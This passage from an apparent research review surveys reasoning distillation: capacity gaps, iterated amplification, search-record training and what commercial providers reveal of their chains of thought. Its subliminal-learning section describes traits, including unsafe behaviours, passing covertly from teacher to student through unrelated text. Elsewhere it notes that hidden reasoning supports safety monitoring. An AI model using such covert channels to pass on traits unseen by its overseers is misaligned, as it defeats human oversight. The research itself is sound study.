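Size alone does not explain the pattern. Li and colleagues compared a general 1.5-billion-parameter model with a mathematics-specialised model of the same size. The specialist lost much less from long traces and gained more from the large teacher, so they conjecture that small students lack knowledge of the subject. But the specialist had also had more training in mathematical reasoning, so its advantage could come from knowledge, skill or both. Familiarity with the format may matter too, since models without instruction training had larger gaps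 than instruction-tuned ones. The tokens whose ranking changed most in training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when a fifth of its training data was long traces and the rest short, better than with either kind alone.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated these experiments and added each student's score before training. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the experiments were largely comparing how much harm it did. They suggest several possible causes, including forgetting and a mismatch of style. Students whose weights were updated fewer times were harmed less. That could help explain the harm from long traces, which produce larger gradients according to work by Lan and colleagues reviewed in *Where Do Distilled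 Students Store Thinking?* (2026).

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers scored far above students, and used every problem each teacher had solved as training data. Distillation now usually helped. In the comparison by size, small students learned better from the weaker teacher on eight of the eleven tasks where distillation worked. In the comparison by length, they did so on only two of ten. Where the teachers' own scores differed widely, the stronger teacher produced better or comparable students, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more training data, rather than because it reasoned better. Most results come from single runs on small test sets.

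Neither study varied size and knowledge independently. A cleaner test would be to give a small student the necessary theorems in its context and check whether the long traces then helped.

### Text that passes on more than its meaning

Text can also transmit things that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and have it write unrelated text such as number sequences, code or reasoning traces. They remove anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.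 A control student trains on text from the model without the trait.

In the replication, a Qwen student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred Trump. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers generated by a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones.

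*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that if teacher and student start from the same weights and the learning rate is small enough, transfer occurs whatever the training text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) offers an intuition for why the shared start matters. Imitation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviour that the text never expresses. The Ministral result shows that a shared start does not guarantee a noticeable effect in practice.

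*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that transfer is much weaker between different models. Feng, Springer and colleagues found some such transfer in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They also discuss a related method in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and the trait passes between models more readily. Follow-up work traced this easier transfer to faint references to the trait that had survived filtering, so the trait probably passed through the text's meaning.

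Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and the effect often depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the matching prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA addition. But full fine-tuning transferred the preference when they used far more data, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that it also produces transfer with a simpler optimiser. LoRA therefore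 strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it.

Skills can pass between models this way too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when training changed only the attention layers of both models. A control student stayed at 26.6%.

They also used the teacher that had learned to predict the random network. After training on the teacher's unrelated text, a student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained on the sampled text alone learned to answer in the right format, four whole numbers, but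 its predictions explained none of the variation.

Knowledge in the teacher's weights can therefore reach a student without appearing in the trace, but this is a poor substitute for including it in the trace. The strong results depend on the teacher and student starting from the same model, and the hardest skill also required the teacher's output probabilities. A developer who trains an unrelated student on text from a commercial model usually has neither.

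## Is the transcript of a decomposed or searched solution a complete record?

Some teachers leave a much longer record than an ordinary answer with its reasoning, such as when a person splits a question among several copies of a model, or a program tries many paths and backtracks from those that fail. A student given such a record can still lack the reason for a step, the document it was based on, or the ability to repeat it.

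### How iterated amplification works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method for training models on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. A person who can't answer a question may still be able to split it into easier ones, and the method uses that ability to produce training data.

The person, here called the overseer, receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help answer it. A copy of the current model replies. The overseer reads the reply and asks another subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, the overseer answers the original question. A single model is then trained to give that final answer directly, and copies of the improved model answer the subquestions in the next round.

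At first the model answers at random, so the overseer can correctly answer only the questions they could work out alone. The model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help, the overseer can then answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. If all goes well, a single reply from the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the overseer would have concluded.

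### What a question tree records

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. In a much smaller version, a city is choosing between tram lines A and B. The overseer asks which line would carry more passengers, and a copy of the model reads a survey and replies "A, by 3,000 a day". The overseer then asks which would cost less, and another copy reads the builders' estimates and replies "B, by 40 million euros". The overseer answers "build A".

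| Point in the tree | Written down | Not written down |
|---|---|---|
| The split | The two subquestions | Why the overseer asked about passengers and cost but not noise |
| Passengers | "A, by 3,000 a day" | The survey, and any part of it that the copy distrusted |
| Cost | "B, by 40 million euros" | The estimates, and any figure that the copy rejected |
| The combination | "Build A" | How many euros an extra passenger is worth |

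The survey and the estimates are hidden inputs unless the student gets them too. Whether the value of a passenger is a hidden input depends on the overseers. If the overseer always uses the same value, a student can infer it from many transcripts, as it can the formula for a check digit. Christiano and colleagues hope that a model will pick up an overseer's value judgements in this way. If several overseers disagree and the transcripts don't identify them, the value is a hidden input and the student learns an average. The question about noise may be missing because the overseer never asks about noise, which is a habit the student can copy, or because the overseer saw on a map that both lines run underground, in which case the map is a hidden input.

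### What the 2018 experiments trained on

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human overseer. The table describes each task at its largest size and gives the number of times they called the algorithm.

| What the model sees | Example question | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that reorders 64 items | Where is item 3 after ten reorderings? | 7,000 |
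| 64 definitions such as x = f(y, z), and a table for f | What is the value of x? | 6,000 |
| A function on six-digit binary strings | What is its sum over all strings that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| A forest (a set of separate trees) with one labelled point per tree | What is the label in the tree that contains x? | 20,000 |
| 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | 24,000 |

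For the first question, the algorithm queries the position of item 3 after five reorderings. If the result is 17, it then queries where an item at position 17 would be after five more. If that result is 42, the algorithm returns 42.

The experiments trained two models on different material. The "human predictor" learned from the transcripts to imitate the algorithm, so that the researchers could call the algorithm less often. The main model, the method's product, trained only on questions and final answers. Its training data included the question "item 3, ten reorderings" and the answer "42", but not the intermediate 17. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training" and expect the model to find its own procedure, which will generally differ from the decomposition.

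The main model, however, received the whole reordering rule. The algorithm and its predictor received only parts of it, through the model's replies and through simple look-ups, such as where one item goes after one reordering, which the software answered correctly. The tree therefore used no information about the problem that the main model lacked. The missing 17 is a gap in computation rather than information, because the question and the rule in principle determine the answer.

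The human predictor comes close to having a step-sufficient record. It sees the same information as the algorithm it imitates, and it learns to predict only the algorithm's decisions. It receives the replies to subquestions as input rather than predicting them.

Iterated amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than training on correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions. This reduces what an outside expert would have to supply, but the main model still trained on a great many question-answer pairs that the system generated itself. Generating each pair took three to ten calls to both models. Because the main model trained on each pair about ten times, generating a pair took about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubled the computation per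 question.

These results don't show whether a student can learn a person's unexplained judgement, because the experiments used a hand-written algorithm, which has no such judgement. Christiano and colleagues also say that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The training data did include one kind of rejection. When the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, the algorithm answered "?", and the main model could learn to do the same.

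### The answer alone or the whole transcript

A developer could instead train the student on the whole transcript. If the student has the same documents as the tree, the transcript adds intermediate results such as the 17. But a transcript in the 2018 design covers only one level of splitting, so it omits the steps that led to the 17. A student weaker than the copy that produced the 17 may need those steps too. Training on the transcript also teaches the student to split questions as the overseer did, and Christiano and colleagues note that solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole.

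For a student without the documents, the whole transcript can be a worse target than the answer alone. Suppose the passenger and cost figures in the tram example are independent and can each take eight equally likely values. Each figure then carries 3 bits of information about the documents, while the final answer, "build A" or "build B", carries at most 1 bit. The loss that training cannot remove is therefore 6 bits on the transcript and at most 1 bit on the answer alone. Adding the trace increases the loss here, unlike in the one-bit file example, because the transcript reveals more about the documents than the answer does. The student also learns to make up a passenger figure and reason from it, which is another case of self-delusion.

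Such a student would do better to learn only the overseer's part, as the human predictor did. It would write the subquestions, pass them to a model or tool that can read the documents, and combine the replies.

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano considers a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He suggests that any extra information the user has will be "naturally absorbed" into the prediction problem, because the system predicts the user's behaviour from what it can observe. The result is the same averaged behaviour that worked badly for the student at the poisoned doors.

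Christiano's main objection concerns ability. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in three seconds, and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can stack them only if it takes ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many measures, the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time. The ordinary training loss leads to the same result:

loss = −0.95 log p(fast success) − 0.05 log p(failure)

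The robot can't succeed quickly, so it can lower the loss only by making failure more likely. Slow success, which is what everyone wants, doesn't appear in the formula because the person never succeeds slowly.

The same can happen to a student trained only on answers. If it can't follow ten reorderings in a single pass, it learns to guess a position immediately. A transcript would at least show it a slower method that it could carry out.

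A forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible student may recover the missing process from the answers. A good enough imitator of a planner's decisions should learn something close to the planning itself. The author considers this dangerous because the developer would have trained a planner without intending to. Christiano and colleagues expect the student to learn a different procedure from the one in the tree. Both could be right, because many procedures can produce the same answers, and training on answers alone does not determine which one the student learns.

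### The attempts that a published solution leaves out

A mathematician who publishes a proof usually leaves out the attempts that failed. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that this omission explains why models trained on published solutions struggle with hard problems. They give the name Meta Chain-of-Thought to the exploration that comes before a solution, and write the whole process as

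q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

Here q is the question, the z's are the unpublished exploration, the s's are the published steps and a is the answer. The probability of a published solution is then a sum over every exploration that could have led to it:

p(s₁, …, s_n, a | q) = Σ p(s₁, …, s_n, a | z, q) × p(z | q)

Each step of the exploration may be easy to predict from the one before, but a student that sees only the published solution has to predict its first line from the question alone, which can be arbitrarily hard.

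Xiang and colleagues use the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad as their example. A line rotates about one point of a finite set until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats. The problem is whether some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. A proof that one does takes a few sentences and no advanced theory, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found one. The proof begins with a line that has about half the points on each side, and the reason for that choice becomes clear only after the line has turned. According to Xiang and colleagues, most contestants tried standard geometric constructions that don't help, and those who succeeded experimented with drawings. The published proof doesn't include the failed constructions or the drawings.

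The exploration is a hidden input for a student that sees only the published proof. The proof can be answer-sufficient, since anyone who follows it will accept the conclusion, but it is not step-sufficient, because its first line depends on the exploration. An able student could redo the exploration from the question, but could not recover the travel policy that way.

Xiang and colleagues cite results on HARP, a set of competition problems grouped by difficulty, as evidence. Most models wrote solutions about as long as human solutions at every level. OpenAI's o1 models wrote about as much as people on the easiest problems and far more on harder ones, and their lead in accuracy generally grew with difficulty. These results fit the argument, but OpenAI hadn't published o1's training data, and the o1 models differed from the others in more than the length of their reasoning. Xiang and colleagues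 also accept that a network can do some of the exploration internally.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues gives more direct support. They inserted wrong steps into correct solutions, following each with a marker to go back and then the right step. With wrong steps inserted at a rate of 50%, the accuracy of a model with only 124 million parameters rose from 78% to 94% on hard problems.

### Students that learn the search

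Yang, Abbeel and colleagues had already trained students on an expert's intermediate computations in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022). In their maze task, the expert used breadth-first search, which spreads out from the start one step at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. Each time the search expanded, Yang and colleagues saved a picture of the visited squares. The student learned to produce each picture from the one before and to read its next move from the final picture.

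This student reached the goal every time in mazes it had never seen. A student trained only on the expert's moves never reached the goal in new mazes, although it almost always did in the mazes it had trained on. A third student learned to predict the pictures as a side task but chose its moves directly. The side task helped only in small mazes, so the richer training data alone does not explain the gain. However, the student that imitated the search also ran its network once for every picture, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of that extra computation from that of the right steps.

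In Yang and colleagues' second main test, two robot arms swept particles into bowls. The expert was a script that had access to the objects' positions, while the student received only camera images and the positions of its arms. The researchers trained the student to predict the script's next target point, such as the centre of the pile, before choosing a movement. Its best result during training was 83.9% of the particles in the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the previous best method. The script's extra input did little harm here because the centre of the pile is visible in the image.

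For a set of simple video games, the record included only the best path the expert's search found and the position at its end, because the full search was too complicated to write out. The student still did better than plain imitation, so an incomplete search record can still be useful.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, compared full search records with final paths in Countdown, a game in which the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Simple search programs attempted 500,000 games and solved about 57% of them. One language model with 250 million parameters was trained on these searches, including the failed ones. Another was trained on a correct path for every game. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new games and the other solved 25.73%, even though the search data included only about 285,000 correct solutions, compared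 with 500,000 in the other training set.

Even these records are incomplete. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out the current numbers, the goal checks, the order of exploration and each return to an earlier state. They left out the scores the programs used to judge which states were promising, and the rules for abandoning a branch. A student model can learn the scores because they follow from the recorded numbers by a fixed formula.

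Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, recorded runs of the A\* algorithm, which always picks the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost to explore next. Each line of the record gives a state and both costs. They designed the record so that a reader of any part of it can predict the next token, which makes it step-sufficient by construction when the program breaks ties in a fixed way. A network trained on such records reproduced entire searches, thousands of tokens long, without error in over 90% of new mazes.

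They also tested students on 200 puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes.

| Parameters | Training text | Solved (%) | Solved by the shortest route (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Solutions only | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| 45 million | Search records | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| 45 million | Search records, then shorter searches of its own | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| 175 million | Solutions only | 95.7 | 90.0 |
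| 175 million | Search records | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| 757 million | Solutions only | 96.5 | 92.2 |

One percentage point is two puzzles, so the differences at 175 million parameters are small. The results on mazes were clearer. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, students trained only on solutions did much worse than those trained on searches. With enough data they caught up with the weakest of the search-trained students, but their accuracy fell quickly as the mazes grew.

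The third row of the table comes from a student that no longer copied A*. Lehnert and colleagues sampled many searches from the trained network, kept any that found an optimal solution in fewer tokens than the original record, and trained the network on those. After three rounds, the network's searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

### When a search record holds a student back

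In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result in the same number game, Countdown. They also compared models trained on searches with models trained on solutions, but they gave both the same amount of computation at test time. The search-trained models used it for one long search. The solution-trained models used it for many short attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Under this rule, the solution-trained models did better in Countdown, while the search-trained models did better in Sudoku.

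The two Countdown results are compatible. Gandhi and colleagues compared a long search with a single short answer. Qin and colleagues allowed extra attempts, which gave the second student a way to try again and an outside check for success, both missing from its training text. In Countdown the check is simple arithmetic. Without such a check, the student would have to choose among its own attempts, and the comparison could come out differently.

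Qin and colleagues also found that training on search records limited the student's performance. The program behind the records solved 57% of the games, and the student closely copied its order of exploration, including the wasteful parts. Students with between 3 and 144 million parameters did about equally well when trained on the records, whereas students trained on solutions improved with size. When the researchers removed the last step of each search from the record, so that the student had to work it out internally, the student did about as well as the one trained on solutions. After reinforcement learning, the search-trained student solved nearly 70% of games, more than the program it had learned from.

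Sudoku was different because the program's records reached a solution for about 97% of the puzzles, far more than any of the students solved, so the students had more to gain from copying them. Sudoku searches are also much deeper.

A full record can also mislead a student model. The decision to continue or go back should depend only on the current state of the search, but *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports that in networks trained on running records, the route to that state also affects the decision. The proposed remedy limits what the network can attend to and leaves the training data unchanged.

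### Learning the result without the search

A student model doesn't need the record of a search if it can learn the outcome directly. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches through future moves, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games. Producing these 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the estimates from the position alone, then played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

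The student reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, though it had never seen most of the positions in any new game. Its teacher, Stockfish, was still much stronger, with a rating of 2711 to the student's 2299 in a tournament between programs. By the standard rating formula, that 412-point gap means the student would score about 9% against Stockfish. Increasing the student from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Leela Chess Zero, another program in the tournament, was rated 2418 when it played from its network's evaluations without search and 2858 when it searched.

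Learning the result directly therefore works well when the student has the same inputs as the search, examples are plentiful, and new problems are no harder than those in training. The chess student also had richer targets than most because it learned a value for every legal move, not only the best one. The case for a record is stronger when examples are scarce or when new problems, like the larger mazes, need more computation than the student can do in one pass.

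Stockfish, the chess student's teacher, had access to the earlier moves of a game, while the student received little more than the current position. Under the rules, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The student's input did not show whether this was about to happen, so Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround.

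## What do commercial models show of their reasoning?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all withhold the raw chain of thought of their current hosted models. Users get a summary, an encrypted copy that only the provider can read, or just the answer. A developer who trains a student model on these outputs therefore can't decide what goes into the record, unlike the researchers who recorded searches.

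### What each provider returns

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. On recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. Each block of reasoning also has a signature, an encrypted copy of the full text. The developer sends the signature back unchanged with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so the model can continue from what it wrote.

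Google's *Gemini thinking* describes nearly the same arrangement. The introduction to Google Cloud's *Thinking* says users of Google's Agent Studio can see the "full thinking process", but a later passage describes the same display as a summary. The Japanese edition of this guide, *思考モード*, includes Gemini 4 Argon and says summaries are available for every model from Gemini 2.5 onwards.

OpenAI also provides summaries only on request, and organisations may first have to verify their identity. xAI's *Reasoning* offers summaries for Grok 4.7.

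The table dates the hosted models by their documentation and the two open-weight models by their release. OpenAI's entry predates GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Reasoning the user can read | Encrypted copy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None by default, summary on request | Always | November 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | Summary | With every reply from the Responses API | November 2026 |
| Gemini 3 models | None by default, summary on request | Always | May 2026 |
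| GPT-5.5 | None by default, summary on request | On request | June 2026 |
| gpt-oss (open weights) | Raw chain of thought | Not needed | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | Raw chain of thought | Not needed | January 2025 |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where they can see every token it generates, so the company that trained it cannot withhold the reasoning. OpenAI has both open-weight and hosted models. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process the raw reasoning text and states that the company's hosted models will not offer it "for the time being".

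The encrypted copy is a complete record for the provider, but a student model cannot learn from it. The copy can also make earlier reasoning a hidden input to later answers, because recent Claude models keep the reasoning from all previous turns in context by default. Suppose Claude works out a delivery date while answering one question, doesn't mention it, and uses it to answer the next. A student trained on the visible conversation has to predict the second answer without the date. With gpt-oss, developers are supposed to remove earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer, which prevents later answers from depending on it.

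### How practice changed after o1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without showing its raw chain of thought. Its stated reasons were safety monitoring, user experience and protection against copying. On monitoring, OpenAI argued that a company can look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning only if it hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning presentable. Unpolished reasoning may contain things the company doesn't want customers to read.

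Anthropic at first showed users Claude's own thinking text. By June 2025, it was returning summaries for Claude 4 models, with the first few lines in more detail. Claude Mythos Preview no longer had these detailed opening lines, and as of April 2026, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says the model returns an empty thinking field by default. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models now have the same default.

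Reasoning summaries also became available for xAI's models. Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* announces them for a coding model from August 2025, and by June 2026 xAI offered them for Grok 4.3.

### Reasons and objections

In their current guides, OpenAI says it shows summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning "for safety", and Anthropic says it uses summaries to prevent misuse, which it does not define. Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting the summary is speed, because the answer starts to arrive sooner. Showing or omitting the summary does not affect how well the model reasons, because the model never receives the summary.

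In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) describe exposed reasoning as a risk to intellectual property and add that it may reveal confidential instructions or private information from the context. This second risk matters for distillation because the student often lacks that information. In the earlier one-bit example, a summary that replaced "the file says 1" with "I checked the file" would no longer be answer-sufficient.

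In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. Anthropic said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. It accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and notes that leading laboratories use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

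Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune both attributed the claims to Anthropic. Lichtenberg placed them in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

A secondary account, *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's exchanges targeted reasoning and chain-of-thought data, and MiniMax's targeted coding and tool use. If these counts are right, DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges and MiniMax for nearly 80%. Hiding the chain of thought offers limited protection against copying of coding and tool use, because the code and tool calls are in the visible output. Claude 4 models were already returning summaries of their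 reasoning by then, so text copied from their thinking fields would mostly have been summaries.

Users also object that they pay for the full length of the hidden reasoning, which can be most of the bill. In a sample usage report from OpenAI, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding tool saves on the user's computer and finding that the thinking block held a 600-character signature and no text. McCanna adds that the text the tool displays as thinking is only a summary.

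An API may omit the reasoning summary even when the user requests one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report missing summaries for o3. According to one reply, this is known behaviour, particularly when a request includes tools. A training set made from o3's summaries could therefore underrepresent tasks that involve tools.

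### How a summary is made

Anthropic uses a separate model to summarise the reasoning, and delivers the summary while the reasoning is still going on. Google also sends its summaries in pieces. A summary written during the reasoning has to describe early steps before their outcome is known, so it may present an approach as a plan and never make clear that the approach failed.

Anthropic says its summaries of Claude's reasoning preserve the key ideas. It removes some reasoning for safety reasons and returns only an encrypted block, with no readable summary.

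Zhang and colleagues found that non-empty reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had a median length of about 592 tokens. The reasoning behind them was typically 4.2 times as long, which suggests about 2,500 tokens for a typical summary. DeepSeek-R1's visible traces averaged about 6,131 tokens on questions from the same public collection. By a rough automatic count, 97% of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were in the first person and 93% had sections with bold headings.

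A summary a quarter as long as the raw reasoning may keep more than a quarter of the useful information, since raw reasoning often repeats itself. But the summariser has to leave something out, and the easiest things to cut are those the final argument doesn't need, such as failed attempts, repeated checks and expressions of doubt. Intermediate values can also be lost if the summary describes a calculation instead of carrying it out.

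In one example, GPT-5.4 mini was asked which number k makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). The summary of its reasoning describes a plan to calculate both vectors, set up a proportion and solve it, but contains no calculated vector, no equation and no value of k. The visible answer includes the vectors (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), the equation and the solution k = −1/3. A student model that trains on both texts therefore gets the calculation only as a finished solution.

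The summaries in the providers' own samples include more detail. Anthropic's summary for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 includes every division. xAI's summary for a projectile problem includes the energy equation and the resulting speed. Google Cloud's summary for x² + 4x + 4 = 0 shows the model trying 1 and 4 as the two numbers it needs, rejecting them because they add up to 5, and later checking the solution in several ways.

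These samples show that summaries can keep values and failed attempts. But the providers chose the questions, which were easy and probably left little reasoning to shorten. It is much less clear how much summaries keep on hard problems, because outsiders can't see a hosted model's full reasoning to compare it with the summary. They can make that comparison with an open-weight model, but only using their own summariser rather than the provider's.

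### A constructed example

The following trace and summary are invented. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 4 nor 6. The raw chain of thought reads:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Numbers in both lists are multiples of 24, and there are 4 of those. So 100 − 25 − 16 + 4 = 63. Hmm, let me try this on 1 to 12. I have to remove 4, 6, 8 and 12, which leaves 8 numbers. But my method gives 12 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 7. The number 12 is in both lists and it isn't a multiple of 24. So I need multiples of 12, and there are 8 up to 100. 100 − 25 − 16 + 8 = 67.

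A summariser might turn this into:

> I counted the multiples of 4 and of 6, adjusted for numbers in both groups, and checked the method on a smaller range. The result is 67.

Every statement in the summary is true, and it would tell a customer roughly how the model reached its answer. But it has several gaps as training text for a student.

| In the raw trace | In the summary | Can the student recover it? |
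|---|---|---|
| 25 and 16 | Not stated | Yes, by dividing 100 by 4 and by 6 |
| 8 numbers in both groups | "Adjusted" | Yes, if it knows to count multiples of 12 rather than 24 |
| The wrong result, 63 | Not stated | No, because many other mistakes fit the same summary |
| "Hmm", followed by a test | "Checked the method" | No, because the reason for testing is gone |
| The test exposes the error | The test comes last and seems to confirm the method | No, because the summary reverses the order |

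The student can work out the correct answer from the question, but it has to do the whole calculation silently, between "the result is" and "67".

Losing the details of the check is more serious. In the raw trace, the model tests its formula on a small case, gets 7 instead of 8, and uses the difference to find its mistake. The summary mentions the check but includes none of the work. Training on such text rewards the student for writing that it has checked its method, whether or not it has. The text also contains no example of a failed check or of what to do after one.

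### Material that the first model never wrote

A second model can add to the reasoning as well as shorten it. For the trace above, the summariser might write, "I used the inclusion–exclusion principle with the least common multiple of 4 and 6." This correctly describes the final method and could help a student more than the vague word "adjusted". But neither "inclusion–exclusion principle" nor "least common multiple" appears in the raw trace, where the model found 12 by testing a small case. The summariser would have supplied both terms from its own training.

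Such additions can't restore a hidden input that the summariser never saw. If the summary S depends only on the question X, the raw chain C and the summariser's own random choices, then

I(S;R|X) ≤ I(C;R|X)

The summary cannot reveal more about the hidden input R than the raw chain did. If the summary added a detail about the travel policy, for instance, that detail would be a guess, and the student would learn it as a fact.

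Readers who see only a summary of the reasoning can't easily tell what the summariser added. OpenAI's sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" includes a suggestion that it might be nice to hint at the charm of Paris, with its history, art and culture, but the answer only states that the capital is Paris. The model may have considered the idea and dropped it, or the summariser may have added it.

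The vector problem is a more harmful case. The question requires ka + b, or k times the first vector plus the second. In the summary, the model plans to "compute k as a + b", which is wrong, but the working in the answer is correct. GPT-5.4 mini may have written the false step and then corrected it, or the summariser may have garbled a correct one. Either way, a student that trains on the summary gets a false step followed by a correct answer.

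## How well do students learn from shortened, summarised or reconstructed reasoning?

Summaries leave out checks, failed attempts and sometimes the calculation itself. To measure how much this harms a student model's learning, researchers take one set of teacher outputs, alter the reasoning in several ways, and train a fresh copy of the same student on each version.

### Half a thought and no thought

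In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding an order in a shop's records. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attempted 3,000 practice tasks and wrote some reasoning before each action. Another Gemini call judged the attempts, and the 2,322 it accepted became the student's training data.

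The blocks of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters. Lù and Reddy trained further copies of the student on the same attempts with each block cut off after 500 characters, cut off after 250, or removed. They tested the students on 381 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on websites built to imitate real types of site.

| Reasoning in the training text | Success (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
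| Full | 41.5 | 158 |
| None | 33.6 | 128 |
| Cut at 500 characters | 31.0 | 118 |
| Cut at 250 characters | 26.8 | 102 |
| Full, from a teacher with a larger thinking budget | 24.4 | 93 |
| Student before this training | 31.0 | 118 |

The full, cut and reasoning-free versions contain the same actions, so the differences in students' results come from the text before each action. Students trained without the reasoning solved 30 fewer tasks than those trained on the full version. Students trained on reasoning cut at 500 characters solved ten fewer still, which could be chance, but the further drop at 250 characters is harder to explain that way.

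Lù and Reddy suggest that traces cut short teach the student to stop in the middle of a thought. For example, a teacher asked to open the most recent pending order might write, "The newest order is at the top of the list, but it's already complete. The one below it is pending, so I'll open that," and then click the second order. If the text is cut after "the top of the list", the student trains on a remark that points to the first order and a click on the second, without the text that explains the click. A student trained without any reasoning avoids this mismatch because it sees only the page and the click, and the page shows which order is pending.

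In principle, the surviving half of the reasoning can't make the teacher's action harder to predict, because conditional mutual information is never negative. The harm probably arises when the student has to generate the reasoning itself. It writes an opening remark that may be wrong, stops where the teacher would have gone on to check it, and then acts with that remark in its context.

### A larger thinking budget and a weaker student

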